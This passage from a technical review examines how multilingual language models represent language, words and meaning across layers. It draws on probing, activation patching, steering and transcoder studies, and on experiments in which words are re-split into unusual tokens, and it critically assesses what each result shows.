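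Being a mixture-of-experts model may matter more. Like Sarvam, GPT-OSS-20B is one, and it had the lowest accuracy of the six models Kim and Lee tested. But its clearest weakness was in Chinese at the last layer, where Sarvam's probe was accurate again. Sarvam's training on Indian languages may also have made its middle layers unusually language-neutral. With only two mixture-of-experts models, we can't tell these explanations apart.

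Probe design could account for some or all of the fall. Kompella and Mahajan don't give the token position, the number of sentences or the strength of the regularization (a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small), and these could change the result a lot. A probe needs large weights to pick up a small difference between languages, so strong regularization can make it miss even a perfectly consistent one. A small training set also makes such a difference harder to learn.

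Other results suggest that a slight weakening in the middle isn't unusual. For one comparison on Qwen2.5, *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports probe scores of 94.2 at the first layer, 91.8 in the middle and 92.5 at the last. The dip is about two points, compared with almost 60 in Sarvam. In two models, the mixture that Bayazit and colleagues fitted also became less certain and then more certain again, and they conclude that the choice of probe is "itself part of the claim". The obvious next step is to run one probe with the same settings on Sarvam and Qwen3.

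The probe's recovery after layer 11 is strong evidence that the middle layers keep some information about the input language, even though Kompella and Mahajan write that the middle of the network "strips surface language". Layers 12 to 18 have no access to the prompt except through the states that layer 11 passes on. If those states no longer distinguished Hindi from Tamil at any position, no later layer could tell the two apart. The information must still have been there at layer 11, either at positions the probe didn't use or in a form it couldn't easily decode. Even at its lowest point, the probe's accuracy was more than twice chance.

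### Directions with high variance

Mixture dominance did not detect the text's language in models such as Qwen3-8B because it used only two high-variance directions. When Holmström and colleagues trained probes on those two directions alone, the probes did no better than guessing at layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B, layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3, and 19 to 23 consecutive layers in each Qwen3 model. Probes trained on the remaining directions were 96 to 99 per cent accurate at the same layers.

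OPT and XGLM, whose variance is spread over many more directions, didn't show this split at any layer. Probes identified the language from their high-variance directions about as well as from the full state. In BLOOM-560M, accuracy in the high-variance directions fell only to 77 per cent.

The researchers conclude that the model moves language identity to directions with less variance. But the same result would occur if the language information stayed where it was and other directions began to vary much more. Suppose the language changes one entry by about 1, and the other entries vary by similar amounts. If a later layer makes two other entries vary by thousands, those two will hold almost all the variance, and language will no longer be among the main directions even though its entry hasn't changed.

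Li and Subramani found such large entries in related models, including GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The entries coincided with a few directions coming to hold nearly all the variance in the middle layers. The largest entry reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. This makes a change in relative size at least as plausible as a move to different directions, though Holmström and colleagues studied Qwen3, not Qwen2.5. Training a language probe at an early layer and testing it, unchanged, in the middle layers would help distinguish the two. If the probe still worked, the language information would probably have stayed in much the same directions.

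### Tokens in the middle layers

Knowing that a text is French takes much less information than knowing which words it contains. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe could recover the exact token at each position of English text. Their probe transforms the hidden state and finds the row of the model's own embedding table closest to the result. They applied it to versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and to two embedding models, which developers train to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

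The probe identified tokens most accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around mid-depth. Its accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end, where the state has to represent the next token instead of the current one. The partial recovery suggests that the middle layers still contained at least some of the information the probe couldn't decode there, as with language in Sarvam.

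If the middle layers replaced wording with meaning, they should be good at recognizing paraphrases. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences. For example, "the lamp is left of the vase" means the same as "the vase is right of the lamp", but not the same as "the vase is left of the lamp". A layer passes if its representations of the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to that of the third. When they averaged the states of each sentence, the success rate often dipped around mid-depth and was higher in later layers.

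The layers where tokens are hardest to identify are also those where shared wording most often outweighs meaning. Both can be true because two sentences with nearly the same tokens can have similar states even if a linear probe can't identify any of those tokens. The researchers describe the layers between about 40 and 60 per cent of the way through the network as transitional, with wording harder to decode and meaning not yet well organized.

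Their result is consistent with the evidence that languages overlap most at similar depths, because sentences in different languages usually share few tokens. But it weakens the assumption that high similarity in the middle layers means the model has abstracted away from wording. Rizwan and colleagues found that even the embedding models often failed when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the lamp example.

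### Words and their endings

Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's lexeme and its inflection. "Walked" and "walks" share the lexeme "walk" but have different inflections. The probes used the state at the word's last piece, and the study covered 25 models and six languages.

| | Word identity (lexeme) | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| English, early layers | 80–100% | 90–100% |
| Change with depth in English | declines, least in large models | almost none |
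| Turkish | falls from 95% to 25% | about 80–90% throughout |
| Selectivity | close to zero | 0.4–0.6 |

Russian and Chinese declined less than Turkish, with 60 to 80 per cent accuracy for word identity in the later layers. The researchers take the near-zero selectivity as a sign that the high early scores come mostly from surface correlations. In the control task, a probe can learn a random label for each word form only if the state identifies that form. Selectivity stayed near zero while accuracy for word identity fell, so accuracy on the random labels must have fallen too. This suggests that exact word forms also become harder to decode with depth.

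Li and Subramani describe a steady decline, without the partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found for tokens. The two studies used different models and slightly different targets (a word's dictionary form for Li and Subramani, the exact token for Rizwan and colleagues), so it isn't clear which difference explains the differing results.

Keeping inflection available is useful for a model because whether a noun is singular or plural affects the words that follow. But Li and Subramani acknowledge that differences in task difficulty could explain some of the gap between the lexeme and inflection results. A probe chooses among thousands of lexemes but only a few inflections, and they found that rare words caused most of the errors. Comparing ten common lexemes with ten inflections would be fairer.

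The decline also seems to be learned. In saved versions of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, word identity became harder to decode as training continued, while inflection was easy to decode from the start. Information that becomes less accessible may still be in the residual stream, however. In the middle layers, probes identified 60 to 90 per cent of words from the residual stream, compared with 20 to 40 per cent from attention outputs. This is consistent with the stream keeping information about the word while attention adds information from its context.

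### Language or spelling

A language probe may respond to script or common words instead of anything more general. Kim and Lee argue against this. They matched the vector for every token in the vocabulary to the closest of their probes' language directions, then checked what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. For Chinese, the share was 16.4 per cent in models trained on a lot of Chinese and 3.9 per cent in English-centred ones. For Spanish, French and German, it was at most 2 per cent. They conclude that models separate languages by structure learned in training, not by surface features.

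These figures only weakly support that conclusion. The higher figure for Chinese might reflect a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens, since assigning tokens at random would give the same pattern. The figures for the European languages are low partly because the scoring relied on accents and other special characters. A Spanish token such as "casa" has none, so it wouldn't count as Spanish.

Text that is valid in two languages is a better test, because its spelling can't determine the language. Martins and Dunn collected about 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of each language reviewed them. For reference, the researchers averaged the states at each layer for Portuguese, Spanish and French, using 400,000 parallel sentences from the European Parliament.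 At the three layers they report in detail, 98 or 99 per cent of ordinary sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

They then put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each ambiguous one and measured only the states of the ambiguous sentence. These states moved towards the language of the context, even though the ambiguous sentence's tokens hadn't changed. The shift was largest when the context was French, although the ambiguous sentence isn't valid French. The model's record of language therefore depends on more than spelling. Some of the shift may just be information that attention copied from the French sentence, so it doesn't show that the model reclassified the ambiguous text as French.

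The movement was largest in the middle layers and much smaller in the first and last. At least here, the middle layers appear more sensitive to language context than the outer ones, which doesn't fit the idea that middle layers are unaffected by language.

Martins and Dunn also conclude that the model favours Spanish for ambiguous text, because a Portuguese context moved the representations of these sentences more than a Spanish one did. The distances they measured don't support this well. At layer 8 of 16, 77 per cent of the ambiguous sentences were closest to the Portuguese average and 23 per cent to the Spanish one. At layer 16, 68 per cent were closest to French, and so were 97 per cent of the sentences with a Portuguese context. The language averages came from parliamentary speech, which is probably a poor reference for short news sentences at that layer. The effect of context is more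 convincing than the preference for Spanish, but both findings come from one small model.

### How a second language changes English concepts

A language can also leave traces in a model's representation of text in another language. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and others English plus one of Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All 40 models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training method.

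This study doesn't use a probe. The researchers measured where a model places 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" lies nearer to "red" or "white". As in the comparison of the Goldfish models, they first fitted a rotation from one model to the other, here using 3,000 other English words. For each contrast, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is then

$$D = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{c}\left|x^a_c \cdot u^a - x^b_c \cdot u^b\right|$$

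where $x_c$ is the state for concept $c$ and $u$ is a vector of length 1 that points from one end of the contrast to the other. If "wedding dress" had a position of 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in the other, it would contribute 0.2 to the sum.

Two English-only models with different random starting weights also differ somewhat, so the researchers subtracted that difference. The remaining difference was positive on average for all eight languages, with medians of 0.16 to 0.53 in the four versions of the experiment. It was small in the token embeddings, largest in the middle layers and lower again at the end. The same concept could move in either direction, depending on the second language.

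We would expect this pattern if the middle layers hold concepts that several languages share, because training on Chinese would then adjust some of the concepts the model also uses for English. The shared space would depend on all of a model's languages, even when the input is entirely English.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the second language from other differences in training. The bilingual model had either the same amount of English as its paired model but twice as much training overall, or the same amount of training but half as much English. The difference appeared in both cases, so it is less likely that extra training or reduced English alone explains it. But adding an unfamiliar kind of English text, such as legal documents, might also shift the concepts, and testing this would show how much of the effect comes from language. The models are also tiny by current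 standards and learned from only about 50 to 100 million tokens.

### Erased, moved or less prominent

The evidence suggests that models keep information about the language of the input. Holmström and colleagues could identify the language from the full hidden state at every layer of all 21 models they tested, and Sarvam's late recovery requires the information to have survived the middle of the network. It is less clear whether models keep the exact words. When a probe recovers only a quarter of Turkish words, the probe may be missing the rest, or the state may no longer contain them.

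These probe results do not show whether information about the language moves to different directions or whether other, larger directions grow around it. The most cautious description is that language becomes less prominent in many models, since it accounts for a small share of the variance but remains easy to decode. Exact words do become harder to decode with a linear probe, so their loss of prominence is not just a smaller share of the variance.

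None of these probes used misspelled or encoded text, so they can't show whether a model that has matched "weahter" to the meaning of "weather" still records the swapped letters. Researchers could test this by training a probe to distinguish the two spellings at the word's last piece. They would need different misspellings for training and testing, or the probe could succeed just by learning which fragments come from typos.

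## Evidence from changing hidden states

Researchers change a hidden state partway through a run and let the remaining layers continue from it, to test whether the model uses the information that readouts and probes find. These experiments are good evidence that models share concepts between languages, at least for simple words. They are less informative about whether the shared concepts are English.

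### What an intervention can show

If editing a state changes the model's answer, later layers must depend on something in the part that the researcher edited.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient:

$$x^{\text{recipient}}_{t,\ell} \leftarrow x^{\text{donor}}_{s,\ell}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the token positions in the two prompts. The model then computes the layers after $\ell$ as usual. Patching replaces the whole state at that position, so the result is easy to interpret only if the two prompts differ in known ways.

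Steering keeps the original state and adds a vector to it:

$$x_{t,\ell} \leftarrow x_{t,\ell} + \gamma v$$

The vector $v$ is often the difference between two hidden states, such as those for "love" and "hate", and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the change.

### Copying a state from one translation to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched hidden states between word-translation prompts of the same kind used in the original logit-lens study of Llama-2. In one run, the donor prompt gives five German words with their Italian translations, then the German word for "book". The recipient prompt gives five French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for "lemon". Both prompts stop at the opening quotation mark, where the translation should begin. The researchers copied the donor's state at that quotation mark into the recipient,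 at a single layer, and checked which word the model would write next.

The prompts differ in both concept and output language, so there are four possible answers. "Lemon" in Chinese would mean that the patch had no effect. "Lemon" in Italian would mean that the copied state contained the output language but not the concept, and "book" in Chinese would mean the reverse. "Book" in Italian would mean that it contained both. For Llama-2-7B, the results over 200 pairs of prompts were:

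| Layer of the patch | Likeliest answer | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | 柠檬 |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | limone |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | libro |

Neither prompt asks for the Italian word for "lemon", so when the model wrote that word, the copied state must have determined the language, while later layers still took the concept from the French word in the recipient prompt. The output language therefore reaches the final position before the concept does. But the model may well have understood the French word much earlier, at that word's own position, so this order doesn't mean that it works out the language first.

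Dumas and colleagues consider two explanations, both of which fit the order in the table. The model might represent a concept separately from its language, then express it in whichever language the prompt requires. Or it might have separate German and French versions of "book", with a different translation route for each pair of languages.

### Averaging a word over several languages

To decide between them, the researchers moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its state at one layer and every later layer. With a German donor word, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book" as long as the replacement began by layer 15. After that layer, the concept of a lemon had already reached the final position.

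They then used the average of five donor states, for the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words for "book". If each state is the sum of a common concept $c$ and a language part $g_i$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(c+g_i)=c+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}g_i$$

Averaging hidden states across languages leaves the concept unchanged and blurs only the language parts. It also improved the translation, making the Chinese word for "book" more probable than with a single donor prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would match none of them, and the translation should have become worse. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages. The same improvement appeared in several other models, including Llama-2-70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23-8B.

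In the main version of this experiment, one of the five donor words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, so some of the gain could come from copying that word. A second experiment reduces this concern. The researchers put averaged states in place of a word that Llama-2 was about to define. For definitions in English, the averaged states came only from words in other languages. The model's definitions were still about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote after seeing the word itself, or slightly closer.

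The averaging result is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it is compatible with an English pivot. If Llama-2 translated the German, Dutch and Spanish words into the English word "book", their states would all contain that word, and averaging would preserve it just as it would preserve a language-neutral concept. Ruling this out would require a test with an ambiguous English word such as "light".

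### Steering with English words

Wu and colleagues used English words to steer the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. They also tried English vectors on arithmetic and computer code, where the output contains no ordinary English sentences.

To test arithmetic, they gave Llama-2 and Llama-3 unfinished sums such as "4=1+", which should continue with 3. They took the difference between the hidden states for two neighbouring numbers in English sums, such as "two" and "three", and added it to the state at the plus sign. As they increased the strength of this change, the models wrote a number that was one too small and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1". The rate of such responses reached more than 90 per cent of 846 cases.

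The first wrong number is better evidence than the correction that follows it, because it shows that English number words and digits share a direction that later layers use. Wu and colleagues take the correction as a sign that the edit changed the models' reasoning, but once "4=1+2" is in the text, a model would probably add 1 to make the sum correct, however the 2 got there. The edit came quite late, at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2, so it may have acted mainly on the choice of the next token.

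The code experiment used Python's "range" function, which counts up to a given end point. A programmer can write either "range(5)" or "range(0, 5)", which states the starting point. For 159 calls in the short form, the researchers subtracted the output vector for the English word "end" from that for "start" and added the result at layer 17 of Llama-2. The model switched to the long form in up to 67 per cent of cases. This is harder to explain as the vector making "start" more likely, since the model wrote "0" instead. However, Python's English documentation uses these words for the function's arguments, so code may be a special case.

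Schut and colleagues compared steering vectors from different languages. Their dataset has 72 target words, such as "animal", each with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. One vector pushed the model towards the topic and another towards the desired output language. Steering counted as successful if the target word appeared and the text didn't become incoherent or repetitive. Across the four models, topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language.

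They argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well, but this assumes that the vectors are equally noisy. Models have seen far more English, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share. The averaging experiment supports this possibility, because combining languages would not have improved translation if the state from a single language were already perfect. A useful test would compare the English vector with one averaged over French, German and Dutch. If the averaged vector worked as well, the English advantage would seem to come from less noisy vectors.

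Schut and colleagues did find a good deal of sharing. Topic vectors from different languages pointed in fairly similar directions, particularly in the early middle layers. The researchers also mixed the hidden states of the same question about a capital city in two languages:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=\alpha\,x_{\text{Dutch}}+(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{English}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, for example, the state is half Dutch and half English. The models could still answer correctly from mixed states, with accuracy generally between that of the two languages. They tended to answer in English. This could mean that the facts are represented in an English-centred space, or only that the models favour English when the signals for the output language conflict.

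### Tracing and swapping features

A patch replaces a whole hidden state, but researchers often want to change only one part of it. They can do this with feature circuits, which are sets of concept-linked features that affect one another.

One way to find features is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the original model's feed-forward steps. If $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward step at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes a list of feature activations $z_\ell$ and uses them to rebuild the feed-forward outputs $m$:

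$$z_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell),\qquad \hat m_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}D_{\ell\to\ell'}\,z_\ell+c_{\ell'}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. Training also penalizes the transcoder for having many features active at once, which encourages each feature to respond to something specific. A feature found at layer 3 can contribute to the output of layer 3 and every later layer. The researchers can calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones and draw the most important connections as a graph.

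Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes how, when the model is asked for the opposite of "small", features for smallness and oppositeness together activate a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. The circuit therefore has three parts: an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language.

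If the model represents the operation, the concept and the language separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. Replacing the features for opposites with those for synonyms should give a word like "little" in the same language. Replacing "small" with "hot" should give "cold", and replacing the French features with Chinese ones should give the Chinese word for "big". A published review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that all three kinds of swap worked well. This evidence is more specific than the evidence from patching because it suggests that the model can apply the same operation to different concepts and express the result in different languages. But it covers only one type of question in one model, and the features come from an imitation of the model's computation.

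*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* also supports a division between language and meaning. It examines accidental code-switching, in which a model changes language mid-answer, and identifies small groups of neurons that help track the intended language. A separate process represents the meaning, though the two processes interact.

### Retraining models on different language mixes

Claude's training mix is fixed, so its circuits can't show whether a shared space depends on English dominating the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* so that they could vary the mix. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90 per cent down to 20 per cent, where all five languages had equal shares. Four models had 12 layers and about 178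 million parameters, and four smaller ones had 4 layers. Another 12-layer model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

They measured how evenly each feature responds to the languages. If $A_k$ is the number of sequences in language $k$ that activate a feature, its multilingual score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{A_k}{\sum_j A_j}$$

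A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In every 12-layer model, the average score was low at first, rose in the middle layers and fell again near the end. The model without English followed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. This is about the clearest evidence available that sharing features in the middle layers doesn't require English. The score doesn't show that the shared features represent meaning, since a feature for commas or numbers would also score highly.

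Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property, but their results don't establish that. Every 12-layer model learned at least four languages, and sharing features may just be an efficient way to fit several languages into one network. The 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer, which the researchers take as a sign that the pattern needs a minimum model size. But those models also learned from simple stories instead of web text, so depth isn't the only difference.

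The training mix did affect how strongly the models favoured English. As the English share rose, the overlap between English features and those specific to other languages grew from 77 to 84 per cent. This fits the logit-lens results, in which models trained on more English usually produced more English readouts. The mix appears to affect which language the shared space is closest to, but not whether a shared space develops.

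To test whether these features affect the output language, the researchers switched off the late-layer features of one language and added those of another, at the strengths they had on a translated prompt. The word in the new language moved up substantially in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but getting it to the top usually required changing further features or trying several strengths. The features therefore influence the output language but don't fully determine it.

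The models' problems with their weaker languages also seem to arise in the late layers. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most near the output. Arabic also posed a problem in the early layers. The tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the processing up to layer 3 went into recombining them. This is consistent with early repair, even in a model whose middle layers are otherwise shared across languages.

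### The order of word order, language and content

In patching experiments, the output language reached the final position before the concept did. Two 2026 studies break this process into finer steps but differ on when the language arrives.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order to the comparison. In English and Dutch, "green" comes before "car", but in French it comes after ("voiture verte"). In the recipient prompt, the model has to produce "the green car" in French, and the text stops just before "voiture". In the donor prompt, it has to produce "the red chair" in Dutch, and the text stops just before "rode" (red). These two next words differ in part of speech, language and content, so there are eight possible answers. In Llama 3 8B, patches at early layers had no effect. The most likely word became "verte" (French for "green") from layer 14, "groene" (Dutch for "green")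 from layer 17, and "rode" from layer 19.

The researchers tested three models on adjectives, verb placement and modal verbs such as "must". In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the effect of word order peaked first, then language, then content. Changing word order alone had a small effect, raising the probability of the corresponding answer by at most 10 percentage points on average, compared with up to 52 points when the patch also changed the language. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the increase was at most 2 points and rounded to zero on two datasets, so the layer where it peaked is weak evidence. Without mGPT, the order holds in five of six cases.

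Llama 3 doesn't seem to pivot through a complete English sentence when it translates. When it translated the German for "the red apple" into French, the English word in its middle-layer readouts was "apple", not "red". When it translated from French into German, the readouts favoured "red". If the model first composed an English phrase and then translated it, "red" should come first in both directions. Instead, the English words followed the word order of the target language. The model could still be using English for individual words.

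Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, patched whole-sentence translations instead of single words. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one. As a control, they used the state from a different sentence with the same pair of languages. If both states have the same effect, the effect can't come from the sentence's content.

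In Gemma 3 4B, the states from the correct and wrong sentences had the same effect at first. Copying either one at layer 16 usually made the model answer in English. With either state, the score against the English reference translation rose from about 8 out of 100 at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16. The correct sentence began to do better than the wrong one only at layer 17. On Belebele, patching with the matching question raised accuracy from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, while the control stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The content transferred in this task may be only the answer letter, though, because the options are A to D in every language.

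Languages other than English mostly took effect later, at layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model starts with English as the default, takes in the content and only then selects the target language. The table compares the relative depths at which each kind of information began to affect the answer. Its figures for the syntax study come from the "voiture verte" example.

| Study | Model | First | Next | Last |
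|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | output language, 0.38 | concept, 0.53 | |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Llama 3 8B | word order, 0.44 | output language, 0.53 | content, 0.59 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B | English, 0.47 | content, 0.50 | specific language, 0.71 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Qwen3.5 9B | English, 0.56 | content, 0.59 | specific language, 0.88 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Llama 3.1 8B | English, 0.41 | content, 0.44 | specific language, 0.75 |

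The other two studies found that a specific language, such as Italian or Dutch, appeared before the content. Some of the conflict is probably due to measurement, because these two studies examined only the next word, while Qian and Scherrer identified the language of a whole translation. After the first word, the model still has access to the original prompt, which specifies the original language, so a switch at the first word may not last.

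The evidence for the late stage is also weak for closely related languages. Patching changed at most 12 per cent of translations from Norwegian Nynorsk into Swedish, and at most 8 per cent from Ukrainian into Russian. The late figures for Qwen and Llama in the table come only from these two pairs. Related languages often begin a sentence with the same word, which would make a switch hard to start. Patching worked better between distant languages, such as Khmer and Chinese (44 per cent in Gemma).

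English can be a default only if it behaves differently from other languages. In the pairs that switched early, the donor prompt explicitly asked for English, so those results alone could reflect an ordinary instruction about the output language. There is also little evidence here of a more general default to Latin script. The paper labels the early group "high-resource Latin", so it might include other widely used languages in that script, but the group's success rates, 68 to 94 per cent, are the same as those for the six English pairs.

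The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that, unlike them, Fierro and others (2025) found that content appeared before language when models recalled facts. A fixed order for all multilingual text therefore looks unlikely.

Qian and Scherrer also searched Gemma for features that could reproduce the switch to English. They used sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but rebuild a hidden state instead of a feed-forward output. Copying or adding whole vectors moved 76 to 97 per cent of answers into English, but changing a few hand-checked features moved only 0 to 5 per cent. For Nynorsk and Swedish, a few dozen features captured most of the difference between the languages, but changing the selected features had almost no effect. A feature circuit may therefore include features that describe a difference well without controlling it, and may miss a signal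 that does control the output.

### Limits of edited states

Most of these prompts are much simpler than ordinary text. Dumas and colleagues used common, easily translated words and didn't test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A shared space for "book" and "lemon" may not extend to such words. *Separating Syntax from Language* includes a check on 27 natural sentences, where two of the three models tended towards the same order. Qian and Scherrer used natural sentences throughout, but only ones that a model handled well in one direction and badly in another, and these may not be typical.

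Edits can also produce states that the model would never reach on its own. For example, averaging vectors shortens them, so two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Qian and Scherrer corrected for this by rescaling their averages. Steering is riskier, because researchers often increase the strength until the output changes. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this can push states outside their normal range, and they checked their outputs for stuttering. That check catches obvious damage, but fluent text could still come from a process the model doesn't normally use.

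Even an edit within the normal range shows only what the model can use. If a shared state for "book" produces the right Chinese word, that state is sufficient for the translation, but the model might normally rely on another route as well. To test whether the model needs the shared part, researchers could remove it and check whether translation fails. An edit with no effect is also hard to interpret, because most of the patches changed only one position at one layer, and the same information may have reached the answer from elsewhere in the prompt.

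## Experiments with misspelled, scrambled and re-split words

Language models can rebuild many words from unfamiliar pieces, often in their early layers, and their answers depend on this rebuilding. They do it best when the spelling is correct and only the tokens are unusual. When most of a word's letters are out of order, the rebuilt word only partly matches the original. An advantage of these experiments over those with translations is that the researcher knows exactly which word the model should recover.

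### Changed spelling and unusual splits

A typo usually changes both the letters of a word and how the tokenizer splits it. Researchers can also change the split alone. A tokenizer always splits "weather" the same way, but researchers can directly give the model shorter pieces from the tokenizer's vocabulary that spell the same word. The splits below are again illustrative.

| Input | Spelling | Tokens |
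|---|---|---|
| weather | correct | weather |
| weather, re-split | correct | we + ather |
| weather, as characters | correct | w + e + a + t + h + e + r |
| weahter | wrong | we + ah + ter |

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-split the questions of 20 benchmarks, either at random or into single characters, and gave them to three chat models that had not been trained on such splits. The table shows how much of their usual performance the models kept on average.

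| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because guessing also earns marks. A model that normally scored 80 per cent on four-option questions would get 25 per cent by guessing, and so "keep" almost a third of its performance. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4 to 36.4 per cent when the text was split into single characters, which is not far above guessing. Qwen fell only from 94.4 to 90.8 per cent, so it must have recovered the meaning of most of the questions.

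Unusual splits can even help. Llama-3.1-8B counted the letters in a word correctly 73.5 per cent of the time when it received them one by one, up from 66.5 per cent. It also got 70.2 per cent of sums with ten-digit numbers right, up from 36.5 per cent, when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right instead of the left. Grouping from the right splits 1000000 into 1, 000 and 000 instead of 100, 000 and 0.

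### How a model rebuilds a word

When "weather" is split into seven one-letter tokens, the model can assemble the whole word only at the final "r" or later. In the simplest form of the early repair account, an attention step at that point can bring in the other six letters, and a feed-forward step can then respond to the combination by adding a vector like the one the model would have received for the single token "weather". Later layers could use this vector much as if the word had arrived whole.

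Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether chat models do this. They gave three models multiple-choice questions one character at a time, including the spaces, at least in the example they print. They then read the hidden state at each position with the input embedding matrix:

$$p_{j,\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{embed}}\,x_{j,\ell})$$

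Unlike the output matrix in the logit lens, the input matrix contains the vector for each token as the model receives it, so it is a more natural way to look for a rebuilt input word. (Some models, including Gemma 2, use the same matrix for both purposes, and for them the difference disappears.)

At each layer, the researchers took the five most probable tokens at every position and pooled them into one set, $P_\ell$. If $T$ is the set of tokens the ordinary tokenizer would have produced, the recovery score is

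$$R_\ell=\frac{|T\cap P_\ell|}{|T|}$$

"What is natural gas?" has five tokens if each word and the question mark counts as one. If all of them except "natural" appear in the pooled set, the score is 80 per cent. For each model, the table gives the score at its best layer and the accuracy the model lost by reading characters. Both are given as ranges over four sets of questions.

| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy lost (points) |
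|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2 | 30.8–35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4 | 2.3–9.1 |

Gemma recovered most words in its early layers. Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and many more in its middle and late layers. A word could count as recovered if it appeared at an unrelated position. When the researchers searched only at the word's own characters, the scores fell only slightly and the curves kept their shape.

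Qwen's results don't fit a simple link between recovery and understanding. It had the lowest recovery scores, yet it handled character-level input about as well as Gemma and far better than Llama. It might rebuild words in a form that doesn't match its input embeddings. It might also work with shorter pieces, since its score was 0.86 for two-character tokens but only 0.39 for tokens of five characters or more.

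Early recovery predicts accuracy loss better within a model family than across families. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 recovered more in their early layers and lost less accuracy on ARC-Easy: 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Across families, Mistral-7B is another exception. Its recovery curve looked much like that of Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy fell by 58.4 points to about 25 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve.

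### Removing the word and blocking its letters

A readable word might play no part in the answer, so Yang and colleagues also removed it. For each word $w$, they took its vector $u_w$ from the output matrix and subtracted the part of the state along it, at all of the word's characters:

$$x_{j,\ell}\leftarrow x_{j,\ell}-(x_{j,\ell}\cdot u_w)\,u_w$$

They did this from a chosen layer through to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started at an early layer but hardly changed when they started at a late one. In Llama, removing the quarter of words it had recovered early caused most of the drop in accuracy, while the many words it recovered later made little difference. The timing of recovery therefore seems to matter more than the highest score, which may partly explain why Llama does badly despite scoring above Qwen.

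The experiment has some weaknesses. Removal that starts earlier edits more layers, so it would probably do more damage even if every layer mattered equally. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output matrix differs from the input matrix, so the researchers removed a different direction from the one they had used to find the word. Removing the direction of an unrelated word would show how much of the damage comes from simply editing the states.

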